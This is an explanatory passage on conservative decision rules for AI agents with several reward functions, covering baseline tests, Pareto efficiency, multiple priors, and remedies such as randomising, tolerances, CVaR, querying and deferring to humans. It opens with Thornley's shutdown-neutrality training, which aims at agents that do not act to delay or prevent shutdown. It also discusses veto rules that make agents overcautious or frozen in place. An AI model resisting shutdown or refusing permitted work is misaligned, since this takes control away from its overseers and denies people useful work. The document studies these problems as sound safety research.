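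The 2025 form of Thornley's proposal, which he calls POST-agency, puts more emphasis on neutrality about when shutdown happens. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is a course of events. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley suggests training an agent by giving it less reward if it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. The agent then learns to vary the length while still doing well at whichever length it chooses.

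*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes tests of this method by Cullen and colleagues. They trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where moving onto a button made the game last longer. They measured usefulness by how many coins an agent collected relative to the maximum for the game length it chose, and neutrality by how evenly it divided its choices among the available lengths. The agents came close to the best possible score on both.

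A perfectly neutral agent choosing between two game lengths picks the longer one half the time, so it presses the button half the time. This is evidence that it does not favour longer games, but Thornley's proposal also needs an agent that will not give something up to change when it shuts down. He expects a neutral agent to meet this requirement too, since people who choose at random between options usually won't give something up to get one rather than another. High neutrality scores alone do not show whether trained agents generalise in this way.

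## Why does the rule permit so little when there are many reward functions?

Suppose the designers in the running example add a fourth reward function, on which Default scores 4 and the other four policies score 3.9. P still beats Default on the first two functions, but it scores 0.1 lower on the fourth, so it fails the baseline test. R and S fail for the same reason, and Q had already failed. Any lottery that gives another policy some probability also scores below 4 on the fourth function, so the agent has to follow Default.

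| Reward functions | Pareto improvements over Default | Efficient policies |
|---|---|---|
| The first three | P, R, S | P, Q, S |
| All four | none | Default, P, Q, S |

Default is now efficient too, because no policy dominates it. R is the only inefficient policy of the five, since P still dominates it. The size of the loss on the fourth function makes no difference, so a score of 3.999999 would have had the same effect as 3.9.

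### What each added function does

Each added reward function adds a condition to the baseline test, so the set of policies that pass can shrink but never grow. The same is true of the set of policies that beat the baseline on every function. Adding a function can occasionally create a Pareto improvement in the usual sense, because a policy that equals the baseline on all the old functions becomes one if it is better on the new function.

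Adding a reward function tends to enlarge the efficient set, because a policy must then match another on one more function to dominate it. An efficient policy can become inefficient only if another policy has exactly the same values on all the old functions and a higher value on the new one. Even then, among the policies with those old values, any that scores highest on the new function is efficient. A policy that dominated it would have to be at least as good on all the old functions. Since the old values were efficient, the dominating policy would have to have the same ones and score higher on the new function, which is impossible.

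As the list of reward functions grows, the baseline test permits fewer policies and efficiency rules out fewer. When there is only one reward function, only the best policy is efficient (apart from exact ties), and the agent is always allowed to move to it. But a long list can make most policies efficient while leaving the baseline as the only one the agent is allowed to follow.

### When no policy beats the baseline

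If the agent can randomise, then no policy beats the baseline b on every reward function if and only if b maximises some weighted sum w₁V₁ + … + wₖVₖ, where no weight is negative and at least one is positive.

One direction follows from the usual argument for weighted sums. A policy that beat b on every function would have a higher weighted sum than b for any such weights.

For the other direction, describe each policy by its gains over the baseline, g = (V₁(π) − V₁(b), …, Vₖ(π) − Vₖ(b)). Because the agent can randomise, the gain vectors of all policies form a convex set. The vectors with k positive entries form another convex set, and if no policy beats b on every function, the two sets do not overlap. By Minkowski's separation theorem, there are then weights, not all zero, such that

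w₁g₁ + … + wₖgₖ ≤ w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ

for every gain vector g and every vector x with positive entries. None of the weights can be negative, because a large enough xᵢ would then make the right side smaller than the left. The entries of x can also be as close to zero as we like, so the left side is at most zero for every policy. No policy therefore has a higher weighted sum than b.

Ruling out every Pareto improvement, including those that only tie with the baseline on some functions, requires a stronger condition. By the weighted-sum theorem, the baseline must maximise a sum in which all the weights are positive. Suppose Q is unavailable and the list contains only the first three functions. All the remaining policies score 4 on the third function, so Default maximises the sum with weights (0, 0, 1), and no policy beats it on every function. But P is still a Pareto improvement. If Q and the fourth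 function are restored, positive weights such as (1, 1, 1, 60) put Default first, with 252 points to 251 for Q, so no Pareto improvement is left.

For any weights that add up to 1, the baseline's shortfall is the highest weighted sum that any policy achieves minus the baseline's own. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the smallest shortfall over all weightings equals the largest gain over the baseline that a policy can secure on every function at once. In the original example, the weights (0, ¼, ¾) give Q and S 4.5 points each and Default 4. The shortfall is 0.5, which equals the gain that a coin toss between Q and S secures on every function.

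Adding a reward function makes new weightings possible and keeps all the old ones, since the new function can have zero weight. The baseline's smallest shortfall across all weightings can therefore only fall or stay the same, and it is zero if the baseline is optimal for any weighting. Designers who add functions out of caution give the baseline more ways to be optimal. If the baseline is to do nothing, a single function that penalises every change is enough to bring the smallest shortfall to zero.

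### Functions that oppose each other

Suppose the list contains a reward function r and its opposite, −r. If these two get equal weights and the other functions get none, every policy has a weighted sum of zero. The baseline is therefore optimal for this weighting, so no policy beats it on every function.

When the set includes both r and its opposite, Pareto improvements may remain, but only among policies that leave the value of r unchanged. If the designers add the opposite of the second function to the original three, a policy must score exactly 4 on the second function to pass. P and S now fail because they score higher than 4. R passes, and so does the coin toss between P and Q, which scores (7.5, 4, 4.5) on the original functions. If every function comes with its opposite, as with the paired features in Syed and Schapire's algorithm, the agent must match the baseline on every function,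 and all policies are efficient.

Several reward functions can also conflict as a group without any two being opposites. If three people divide a fixed sum of money and each wants as much as possible, two of them can gain together, but nobody can gain unless someone else loses.

### How fast the improvements run out

In a simple model, each option is equally likely to score above or below the baseline on each reward function, and its scores on different functions are independent. An option then beats the baseline on all k functions with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which halves with each added function. The table shows the expected number of such options among 1,000 random ones.

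| Number of reward functions | Options that beat the baseline on every function | Efficient options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1 |
| 2 | 250 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 125 | 28.8 |
| 5 | 31 | 157 |
| 10 | 1 | 765 |

The last column comes from a recursion. Let A(n, k) be the expected number of efficient options among n, and assume that there are no ties. Consider the option that scores lowest on the k-th function. It cannot dominate any other option, so the other n − 1 contain A(n − 1, k) efficient options on average, whether or not it is there. The lowest option itself is efficient exactly when no other option beats it on all the first k − 1 functions. Its rank on the k-th function says nothing about its other scores, so the chance of this is A(n, k − 1)/n. Therefore

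A(n, k) = A(n − 1, k) + A(n, k − 1)/n, with A(n, 1) = A(1, k) = 1.

For two functions this gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 7.5 for n = 1,000.

Independence is a strong assumption, because reward functions that developers fit to the same human judgements will probably agree on many comparisons. If all the functions rank the options identically, half the options beat the baseline however many functions there are, and only one option is efficient. When functions conflict, fewer options beat the baseline and more are efficient. With a function and its opposite, no option beats the baseline and all 1,000 are efficient.

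A better baseline also means the rule permits fewer options. If the baseline outscores 90% of the options on each of three independent functions, a randomly chosen option beats it on all three with probability 1/1,000, compared with 1/8 if the baseline outscores only half.

On the other hand, an agent may have far more than 1,000 options. The decision process with 20 states and 4 actions has 2⁴⁰ deterministic policies, and 2⁻²⁰ of them is still about a million. But policies that differ in only a few states have similar values, so their values are not independent draws. The model also leaves out lotteries, which may beat the baseline when no single option does and may dominate options listed as efficient in the table.

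### Many priors and the status quo

Economists reached a similar rule by starting with a person who does not know the probabilities. Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), first circulated in 1986, is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley's decision maker has a set of probability distributions, or priors, and prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every prior, so each prior corresponds to a reward function.

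This leaves many options incomparable, so Bewley adds an inertia assumption. The person keeps the status quo unless the alternative is better under every prior.

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. Someone whose priors put the probability of rain between 40% and 60% will buy the ticket for less than 40 cents and sell it for more than 60 cents, but will do neither at prices in between. Adding more priors can widen this range of prices but never narrow it. If their priors ran from 0% to 100%, they would not trade at any price between zero and a dollar.

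Bewley sees this caution as a strength of his theory. In standard theory, people who disagree about probabilities should be keen to bet with each other, yet few do outside casinos and racetracks. Under his rule, two people bet only if one person's lowest probability for the event is above the other's highest. He suggests the same caution may help explain why many kinds of insurance do not exist and why wages change slowly.

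Bewley does not argue that rationality requires inertia. A person could just as rationally choose an efficient plan that is incomparable with the status quo. Sometimes no efficient plan satisfies the inertia assumption, and his proof that one exists requires further conditions, including that new options are independent of the person's other choices. The proof uses the separation argument above to show that a plan is optimal under at least one prior if no other plan beats it under every prior.

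Bewley also gives an example in which inertia blocks a purchase that was part of the best plan. A woman will earn 3 in bad times or 5 in good times, and puts the probability of bad times between 1/6 and 1/3. She can borrow against this income now. Later, someone may offer her insurance that pays 2 in bad times for every 1 she gives up in good times. If she ignores this possible offer, borrowing 2 is an efficient plan. When the offer comes, a little insurance would help her if the probability of bad times is 1/3 but hurt her if it is 1/6, so she refuses. Yet she could have done better under every prior by borrowing slightly more at the start and planning to take the insurance, however unlikely the offer was.

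Bewley assumes inertia, but Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, derives the same behaviour from status quo bias, the tendency to favour the option one already has. Researchers have observed this bias in experiments and in people's choices of pension plans, electricity services and car insurance. Ortoleva starts with a person's preferences with no status quo and with each possible one. His main axiom is that if a person likes one option at least as much as another when neither is the status quo, they strictly prefer the first option when it is the status quo. Together with more standard axioms, this implies that the person has a set of priors and leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under all of them. If several options are better in this sense, the person chooses among them as if there were no status quo.

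In one version of the model, the person uses a larger set of priors when deciding whether to leave the status quo than when comparing other options. They therefore behave as if they were more uncertain when there is a status quo. Ortoleva cites an experiment by Roca and colleagues in which subjects who already held a bet with unknown odds tended to keep it when offered one with known odds. People usually avoid unknown odds, but here their attachment to the status quo was stronger.

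Ortoleva's result supports the rule as a description of how people choose, which is a weak reason to build it into an agent. If status quo bias is often a mistake, an agent that leaves the status quo only for an improvement under every prior will repeat that mistake.

### A class of environments in which every policy is efficient

So far, every reward function has applied to the same environment. *Servant of Many Masters* extends efficiency to cases in which each person the agent serves has their own utility function and their own model of the environment. The models only have to share actions, observations and number of steps, so that any policy can run in all of them.

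Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider the extreme case of every computable environment (roughly, every environment that a computer program could simulate). They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that assigns a prior probability to each of these environments and maximises its expected discounted reward. Hutter had proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that AIXI's policy is efficient across its class of environments. This is the easy half of the weighted-sum theorem, with prior probabilities as the weights. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is efficient in any class that contains all computable environments.

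Suppose that some policy π′ dominated a policy π. The two would take different actions after some history of actions, observations and rewards that is possible under both. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for π that replays this history, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent takes π's action and 0 at every later step if it does not. In this environment π earns more than π′, so π′ does not dominate π. If the two policies first differ at the third step and γ = 0.9, the gap in discounted reward is 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1.

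A program for the buddy environment only has to contain one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if π is not. The environment also has finitely many states, so the result holds for much smaller classes of environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the theorem for one such class. In all these classes, no policy is a Pareto improvement over any other, including a baseline of doing nothing.

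In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter called efficiency a necessary condition for an optimal agent, and added that a large gain in many environments may be worth a small loss in a few. Maximising the average over environments, weighted by the prior, allows such trades. But Leike and Hutter show that the result depends on the prior. The class of environments is so rich that, for any computable policy, they can construct a prior under which it comes arbitrarily close to optimal. The prior gives most of the probability to an environment where the first departure from the policy brings zero reward forever. Under one such prior, doing nothing is close to optimal.

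The theorem concerns sets of environments, so it applies to an agent that does not know what its actions will lead to. It does not imply that a long list of reward functions makes every policy efficient when the environment is known, though a suitable list can. One such list has a reward function for each state-action pair, which gives 1 whenever the agent takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. A policy's values are then its state-action frequencies, which add up to 1/(1 − γ) for every policy. Raising one therefore lowers at least one other, so all policies are efficient. In the decision process with 20 states and 4 actions, 80 reward functions are enough to make about a trillion deterministic policies efficient, along with every lottery over them.

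### Pareto improvements for everyone

The most ambitious use of a baseline test gives every person alive their own reward function. The AI safety researcher Davidad proposes something close to this in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. He argues that those who use AI to change the course of the world have a duty to come as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". All the stakeholders would contribute their own models and specifications, and the system would look for a Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over a fallback. The fallback is a random dictator, a person drawn by lot who decides for everyone.

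Thomas Cederborg, who analyses the goals that people might give a powerful AI, objected that such a fallback rewards cruelty. If the draw might select a fanatic who would have the AI torture everyone else, the others will concede a great deal to avoid that risk. For example, suppose 1% of people would create a hell 100 times as bad as the best future is good. The expected loss from the chance of drawing one of them is as large as the whole gain from the best future, so these people could demand nearly everything.

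Davidad replied that the dictator would choose only among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). This would rule out torture, which would leave its victims worse off than they would be without the AI.

Cederborg answered that this restriction rules out everything else as well. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he argues that anything a powerful AI does, including doing nothing, makes things worse for someone in a large enough group, and that two people are enough. Bob believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that a world whose fate is decided by an AI that neglects this duty is worse than a world without the AI. Dave is a heretic in Bob's eyes and refuses to be punished. Dave is therefore worse off than in the baseline if the AI punishes him, and Bob is worse off if it doesn't.

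Nobody punishes Dave in the baseline either, but there Bob has no unethical AI to object to. His objection works like the fourth reward function at the start of this section, under which every other policy scores lower than the baseline. The important difference is that the agent in the running example can always follow Default, whereas a world without the AI is no longer available once the AI exists, so even an AI that does nothing fails Bob's test.

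One commenter replied with a model of cakes and torture. Nine heretics and one fanatic have one cake each, and a button can produce twenty more. A heretic's utility is the cake they get minus the torture they suffer. The fanatic's utility is their own cake, plus the heretics' torture, minus the cake given to heretics. If the fanatic gets eleven new cakes and each heretic gets one, every heretic gains 1 and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2. This is a Pareto improvement without torture, although the fanatic takes more than half the new cakes. The commenter expects such deals to exist whenever the possible gains are large compared with people's wish to harm each other, and points out that real fanatics and heretics already trade.

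Cederborg answered that the cake model lets the fanatic trade punishment for cake, whereas Bob regards an unethical AI as worse than no AI, however much he receives. His dislike need not be infinite. With twenty cakes to hand out, a penalty of more than 20 points for an AI that fails to punish is enough to rule out every deal that spares the heretics. If at least one heretic would refuse punishment whatever he was offered, no deal is acceptable to everyone.

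The commenter then asked whether such views would survive if people knew more and thought longer, since the proposals under discussion would have the AI act on the preferences people would have then. He put the chance that objections like Bob's leave no Pareto improvements at 20%. Cederborg replied that it is not enough for most fanatics to change their minds, because a single Bob and a single Dave among billions would still leave no Pareto improvements. The commenter later cited survey figures that suggest hostile preferences are fairly common. Over 16% of respondents agreed that they would like to make certain people suffer even if it meant joining them in hell. This is some evidence that people like the fanatic exist, but it does not show that any of them would refuse every offer, as Bob does.

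The commenter also suggested a different baseline, in which the AI exists but takes no action. Bob can no longer complain that the AI exists, because it exists in the baseline too. But Cederborg imagined a second man who does not consider an AI to be an agent if it never acts. For him, the fate of the world falls into an unethical AI's hands only when the AI does something, so every action is worse than the new baseline. The commenter found this objection much less convincing than the first.

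The rule may permit little even when the baseline is terrible. Suppose everyone is in torment, and two fanatics each want all heretics to suffer. If everyone is a heretic by at least one fanatic's definition, relieving anyone's pain makes things worse by that fanatic's standards.

Cederborg's logic is right. A majority cannot override a veto, so the most extreme preferences in the group determine what passes, however rare they are. Economists seldom face this problem when they call a policy a Pareto improvement, because they leave out people who would resent their neighbours' gains. Whether anyone's considered preferences are as rigid as Bob's is an empirical question that the thought experiments cannot settle.

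A person can have reason to veto a change without being hostile to those who gain from it. Suppose Adam owns a baseball card that he doesn't care about, and his friend Beth would pay $100 for it. If someone gives Beth a copy for free, she gains, but Adam loses a likely sale. He may be worse off overall even though he is glad for her. When reward functions include what people can expect from later trades, many apparent Pareto improvements fail in this way, though a small payment to the loser would often turn them into real ones.

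### Acting only when no objective suffers

The same difficulty arises inside a single agent. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has suggested a way to make an AI cautious when its motives conflict. He has in mind an AI that works somewhat like the human brain, which in his account builds a plan out of many smaller ideas and attaches a predicted reward to each. He suggests that the AI rate a plan by the lowest of these predictions, rather than the average or the highest, so that a low prediction for any part is enough to give the whole plan a low rating. The AI would then find a strange plan unattractive if it was good by some of the AI's values and bad by others. He compares this to a human assistant who, when torn, does only what is clearly good in all respects or stops to ask.

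A commenter described a version with explicit objectives, in which the agent takes only actions that score at least zero on every objective. If zero stands for doing nothing, this is the baseline test with inaction as the baseline. The commenter also pointed out that when outcomes are uncertain, there may always be a remote chance of scoring below zero, so a strict rule could prevent the agent from ever acting.

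Byrnes's version becomes stricter as plans become more complex, because each additional part adds another chance of a veto. If each part independently had a 5% chance of provoking a negative reaction, a plan with 20 parts would pass about 36% of the time, and a plan with 100 parts about 0.6% of the time. Byrnes acknowledges that the threshold for a veto is hard to set, because an AI that is too sensitive can do nothing and one that is not sensitive enough misses real conflicts.

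He adds that such a system needs a default that is always acceptable, such as doing nothing. Another commenter doubted that doing nothing is the best default, since it can clearly be worse than the alternatives. They suggested that the AI instead keep its options open while it gathers information and talks to the people involved. Byrnes agreed that freezing forever would be a bad strategy for people, and eventually for AI systems too, but his proposal is for the period before developers trust the AI. He thinks it is probably easier to give every negative reaction a veto than to ensure that, say, an aversion to deceiving the operator always outweighs the AI's other motives.

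## How can the rule be made less conservative, and what does each remedy cost?

The baseline test rejects a policy for even the smallest loss on any reward function, whatever it gains on the others. Designers can make the test less strict, or give the agent more options or more information. Most of these remedies weaken the guarantee that no function falls below its baseline value.

### Randomising between policies

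In the running example, Q fails the test. A fair coin toss between P and Q has the values (7.5, 4, 4.5) and passes, because the point that P gains on the second reward function offsets the point that Q loses.

*Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization* (2018) notes that randomising can greatly raise the worst-case value. Suppose each of ten policies scores 10 on its own reward function and 0 on the other nine, and the baseline scores 0.9 on all ten. Each of the ten policies fails the baseline test, but choosing among them at random with equal probability gives an expected score of 1 on every function.

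A lottery helps only if some policy gains on the reward function where another loses. When the fourth reward function is included, no lottery satisfies the rule, because every alternative to Default loses 0.1 points on that function.

The guarantee now holds only until the agent tosses the coin. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) models the choice as a game against an adversary who knows the agent's probabilities but not the result of the toss. An adversary who saw the coin select Q could choose the second reward function and limit the agent to 3 points. The agent must also stick with the result, because Q fails if the agent tests it again after the toss.

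How much this matters depends on how often the agent acts. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) observes that randomising suits a decision maker who will act several times and cares about the total, even though any single action might do badly. Such an agent can also alternate between P and Q instead of randomising. If it starts with P, its expected total on the second function is 1 point ahead of Default's after every odd round and equal to it after every even one. An agent that randomises and acts only once has a 50% chance of following a policy that is worse than Default on the second function.

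Choosing at random also doesn't help under some attitudes to risk. *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023) reports that earlier research separated the risk measures that randomization can improve from those it cannot.

### Permitting small losses

A tolerance τᵢ for each reward function changes the test to

Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(b) − τᵢ for every i.

With a tolerance of 0.1 on the fourth function and none on the others, P, R and S pass again. Q still fails because of its loss on the second function. The Pareto step then removes R, which P dominates. Only the constants in the linear programme change, and the result is still efficient among all policies because the test still sets a minimum for each value.

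The agent can now lose up to 0.1 points on the fourth function. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the four functions, P beats Default by

2w₁ + w₂ − 0.1w₄,

which is negative only if w₄ is greater than 20w₁ + 10w₂. The agent therefore gives up very little unless the fourth function matters far more than the first two. If the weights add up to 1, the true loss can never exceed the largest tolerance.

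Someone has to decide how large a loss is acceptable. That limit depends on each reward function's units unless the limit is a fraction of the baseline's value, as it is for Cho and colleagues.

Small losses can also add up if the agent revises its policy repeatedly and uses its current policy as the baseline each time. With a tolerance of 0.1, forty revisions can reduce a score from 4 to 0. If the tolerance is instead 2.5% of the current score, which is also 0.1 at the start, forty revisions can reduce it to 1.45.

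A series of revisions can even lower the agent's score on every function, though each revision raises one of the scores. With two reward functions and a tolerance of 0.1, the agent can move from (4, 4) to (3.9, 4.05) and then to (3.95, 3.95). Forty such pairs of revisions would bring both scores down to 2. The Pareto step would prevent this only if the agent kept the old policy, with its scores of (4, 4), among its options.

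Statistical errors accumulate in the same way. If each revision independently has a 10% chance of exceeding a tolerance, the chance that at least one of ten revisions does so is 65%.

Keeping the original baseline solves the main problem, because no function can then fall more than 0.1 below its value under Default, however many revisions the agent makes. But it doesn't protect later gains. After P raises the first function from 4 to 6, a revision may bring it back to 4, which could matter a great deal to someone who has come to rely on the higher value. The agent also has to keep estimating what Default would achieve, perhaps long after anyone last used it.

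### Trimming the list

Designers can also remove improbable reward functions from the list. If exactly one function is true and the removed functions have a total probability of δ, a policy that passes the test on the rest is at least as good as the baseline with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if the fourth function has a probability of 10%, removing it lets P pass, and the guarantee holds with a probability of 90%.

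This does not limit the size of the loss in the remaining 10% of cases, so P would still pass if it scored −1,000 on the fourth function. An alternative is to keep every function but look at the average result over the worst cases, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, applied CVaR to agents that learn from demonstrations. Such an agent can form a probability distribution over the reward functions that might explain what the demonstrator did. Brown and colleagues object that planning for the worst of these functions makes the agent too cautious, while planning for their average ignores risk. In the version of their method that uses a baseline, the agent maximises

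λ · E[gain] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[gain],

where the gain is the policy's value minus the demonstrator's on the same reward function. A λ of 1 considers only the expected gain, and a λ of 0 only the worst cases. For a list of functions with probabilities pᵢ and gains gᵢ, the average over the worst 1 − α of the probability is

CVaR = max over σ of [ σ − (1/(1 − α)) · Σ pᵢ · max(0, σ − gᵢ) ].

The agent can therefore still find its policy by linear programming.

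In the running example, suppose the first three functions each have a probability of 30% and the fourth has 10%. Default is the baseline.

| Policy | Gains on the four functions | Expected gain | Average gain in the worst 50% of cases | Average gain in the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 2, 1, 0, −0.1 | 0.89 | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| Q | 5, −1, 1, −0.1 | 1.49 | −0.42 | −1 |
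| R | 1, 0, 0, −0.1 | 0.29 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| S | 0, 2, 0, −0.1 | 0.59 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

For P, half of the worst 20% of cases comes from the fourth function, with a loss of 0.1, and half from the third, with no change, so the average is −0.05. If the agent uses this column and chooses among the five deterministic policies, it follows Default when λ is below about 0.05, P when λ is between 0.05 and 0.61, and Q above that.

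The formula also breaks ties. If every reward function has a positive probability, a policy that dominates another has a higher expected gain and a CVaR at least as high. So the chosen policy is efficient whenever λ is above zero, but it may not be when λ = 0.

If the average gain over the worst 5% of cases is zero or more, the policy does at least as well as the baseline with a probability of at least 95%. But the agent doesn't have to keep that average at zero or above. At λ = 0.7 it chooses Q, which has a 30% chance of being a full point worse than Default.

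Brown and colleagues tested a version without a baseline on a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Replacement is expensive, and neglect usually costs little but occasionally a great deal. The agent that maximised expected reward never replaced anything. The agent that considered only the worst 1% of cases always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. An agent between these extremes could give up a little expected reward for a large improvement in the worst cases.

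In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid after a single demonstration that avoided red cells but did not show how bad they were. With λ at 0, the baseline version avoided red completely. As λ rose, it more readily took a shortcut through a red cell. An earlier worst-case planning algorithm by Syed and colleagues also avoided red, but it sometimes took a long time to finish because it tried to match the demonstrator's features so closely. Brown and colleagues state that their method "does not guarantee safety", since the agent is robust only to the uncertainty captured in its own probabilities.

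Later work extended the method to larger problems. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adds that an agent measured against a demonstrator can still outperform it by imitating where it is unsure whether a state is good and departing from the demonstration where it is confident.

Designers may be able to justify removing a scenario without assigning it a probability. *The Value of Human Expertise* (2026) studies robust plans, which minimise the worst possible cost. It proves that, under certain conditions, such a plan does worst in scenarios where a fully informed planner could have achieved the lowest cost possible in any scenario. If experts believe that even a fully informed planner would probably face a higher cost, they can rule those scenarios out. The guarantee on the worst possible cost then depends on the experts being right.

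Trimming makes sense when the list represents uncertainty about a single true reward. If each function belongs to a different person, removing one means ignoring that person's interests, which a probability can't justify.

### Compensating for a loss

When the reward functions belong to different people, those who gain can compensate those who lose. Suppose people can transfer points one for one. Q gives (9, 3, 5), so if the first person gives the second person 1 point, the result is (8, 4, 5), a Pareto improvement over Default. With the fourth function included, the first person can give 1 point to the second person and 0.1 to the fourth, and the result is (7.9, 4, 5, 4).

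Less efficient transfers would also work. The first person gains 5 points from Q and the second loses 1, so the first can make up the loss and still benefit as long as more than a fifth of each point transferred reaches the second.

Actually compensating the loser does not weaken the rule's guarantees, because "follow Q and transfer 1 point" is itself a policy that passes the ordinary baseline test. But the agent must be able to make or enforce the transfer, and the loser must value what they receive. A fanatic like Bob in the previous section, who would refuse any amount of cake, cannot be compensated.

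The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed weaker tests in 1939. A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. It passes Hicks's test if the losers could not profitably pay the winners to give it up. Q passes both when points are transferable, because its gains total 6 and its only loss is 1. Neither test requires anyone to pay, so the agent may follow Q and leave the second person with 3. The rule then no longer guarantees that each person gets at least their baseline.

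Kaldor's test can also approve a change and then approve its reversal, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose policy A gives two people (6, 2), which transfers could turn into (3, 7), and policy B gives them (2, 6), which transfers could turn into (7, 3). Moving from A to B passes the test because (7, 3) is better for both than (6, 2). Moving back to A also passes because (3, 7) is better for both than (2, 6).

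If the reward functions represent uncertainty about one person's true reward, there is nobody to compensate. A gain on the first function does not help if the second turns out to be the true one. Only a gain on the same function can make up for a loss, so comparing whole plans permits more than testing each step, because a gain at one step can offset a loss at another.

### Asking about the functions that block improvement

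An agent that is unsure which reward functions belong on the list can ask. In the running example with four functions, the most useful question is whether the fourth one matters. If it doesn't, P, R and S pass; otherwise the agent stays with Default. Asking only about the second function wouldn't help, because every alternative would still fail on the fourth. Q would pass only if the agent learned that neither the second nor the fourth function matters.

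Asking the human preserves the baseline guarantee if the answers are correct. But it takes the human's time, so the agent has to choose its questions well.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. The agent asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is this reward at least b?", with b halfway between the bounds, so each answer halves the range. After each answer, the agent finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most that another policy could beat it by under any reward function that fits the answers so far. When the maximum regret reaches zero, the policy is optimal under every remaining reward function.

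To choose which reward to ask about, the agent considers each action in each state and multiplies the width of its reward range by how often the current policy takes it. The agent does the same for the rival policy that causes the most regret, then asks about the reward with the largest product. A reward that neither policy ever collects cannot affect the regret between them.

Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random decision processes with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, the agent found a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 questions. At that point, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width. An agent that always asked about the widest range learned more about the reward function, cutting the total width to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly.

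In a second test, the agent divided computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret was close to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations. The experiments assumed that every answer was correct, and Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh apply similar reasoning to side effects in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch across a building. It could cross a clean carpet, move a box or open a door, but it doesn't know which of these its user would mind. The robot treats every unknown feature as locked, meaning that the feature must not be changed, until the user says otherwise. This resembles a baseline test in which each unknown feature has its own reward function that penalises any change.

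The robot first identifies the relevant features, which are those that the best permitted plan would change for some combination of answers. In one example, one of the boxes and one of the doors are irrelevant because no best plan changes them. The robot then asks a single question about at most k relevant features, chosen to minimise the largest possible loss compared with the best question it could have asked.

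In 1,500 simulated trials on a grid with ten carpets, the method found the best question by this standard in every case the researchers could check against an exhaustive search. It outperformed a simpler heuristic most when many features were relevant and the robot could ask about only some of them. Approximations can make the questions less useful, but they don't reduce safety, because the robot still changes only what the user has permitted.

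That method assumes the robot already has a safe plan and is looking for a better one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider a robot without a safe plan. The robot asks the user about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. To choose its questions, it looks for irreducible infeasible sets, which are sets of features that block every plan if all of them are locked, but leave some plan open if the user frees any one of them.

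In one example, the robot can reach its goal by changing features 1 and 2 or features 1 and 3. The irreducible infeasible sets are {1} and {2, 3}. Feature 1 has a 50% chance of being free to change, and features 2 and 3 each have a 60% chance. A robot that starts with the feature most likely to be free asks about 2 or 3 first and needs 2.24 questions on average. Starting with feature 1 lowers the average to 1.7, because the robot can stop after one question if feature 1 can't be changed.

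### Deferring to a human

Instead of asking about reward functions, an agent can propose a policy and let a human decide. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse this as an assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing what it is. The game has four steps:

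1. Chance determines the human's utility function, or several functions if her preferences are incomplete, and any errors she will make.
2. The human sends the robot a record of her choices between options.
3. The robot estimates her utilities from these choices and selects a new act to compare with the status quo.
4. The robot carries out the act, does nothing, or defers. If it defers, the human either allows the act or switches the robot off and keeps the status quo.

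With a single utility function, the reason to defer is that the human has information the robot lacks. Suppose the new act is equally likely to be 4 points better or 4 points worse than the status quo. Acting and doing nothing are then both worth 0 on average. Deferring is worth 2 if the human never makes mistakes, because she allows the act only when it is better, and 1.6 if she errs 10% of the time. But if the robot is certain that the act is 4 points better, acting is worth 4 and deferring to the same error-prone human is worth only 3.6.

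When there are several utility functions, the robot compares value vectors by dominance. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the human keeps the status quo unless the new act is better, so she applies something like the baseline test herself. Their proposition has four cases. In these cases, a boundedly rational human is one who sometimes misjudges her own utilities.

| Human | Robot is certain of her utilities | Robot is uncertain |
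|---|---|---|
| Rational | Deferring is never dominated | Deferring is never dominated |
| Boundedly rational | Deferring is always dominated | It depends on the case |

They add that these results hold when one act is strictly better than the other. Otherwise, the robot "remains undecided" and takes no action.

This restriction matters because humans make mistakes. Suppose the robot proposes Q to a human with the first three utility functions, and she wrongly accepts it 10% of the time. Deferring is then worth (4.5, 3.9, 4.1). Neither Q nor Default dominates deferring, even if the robot is certain of her utilities.

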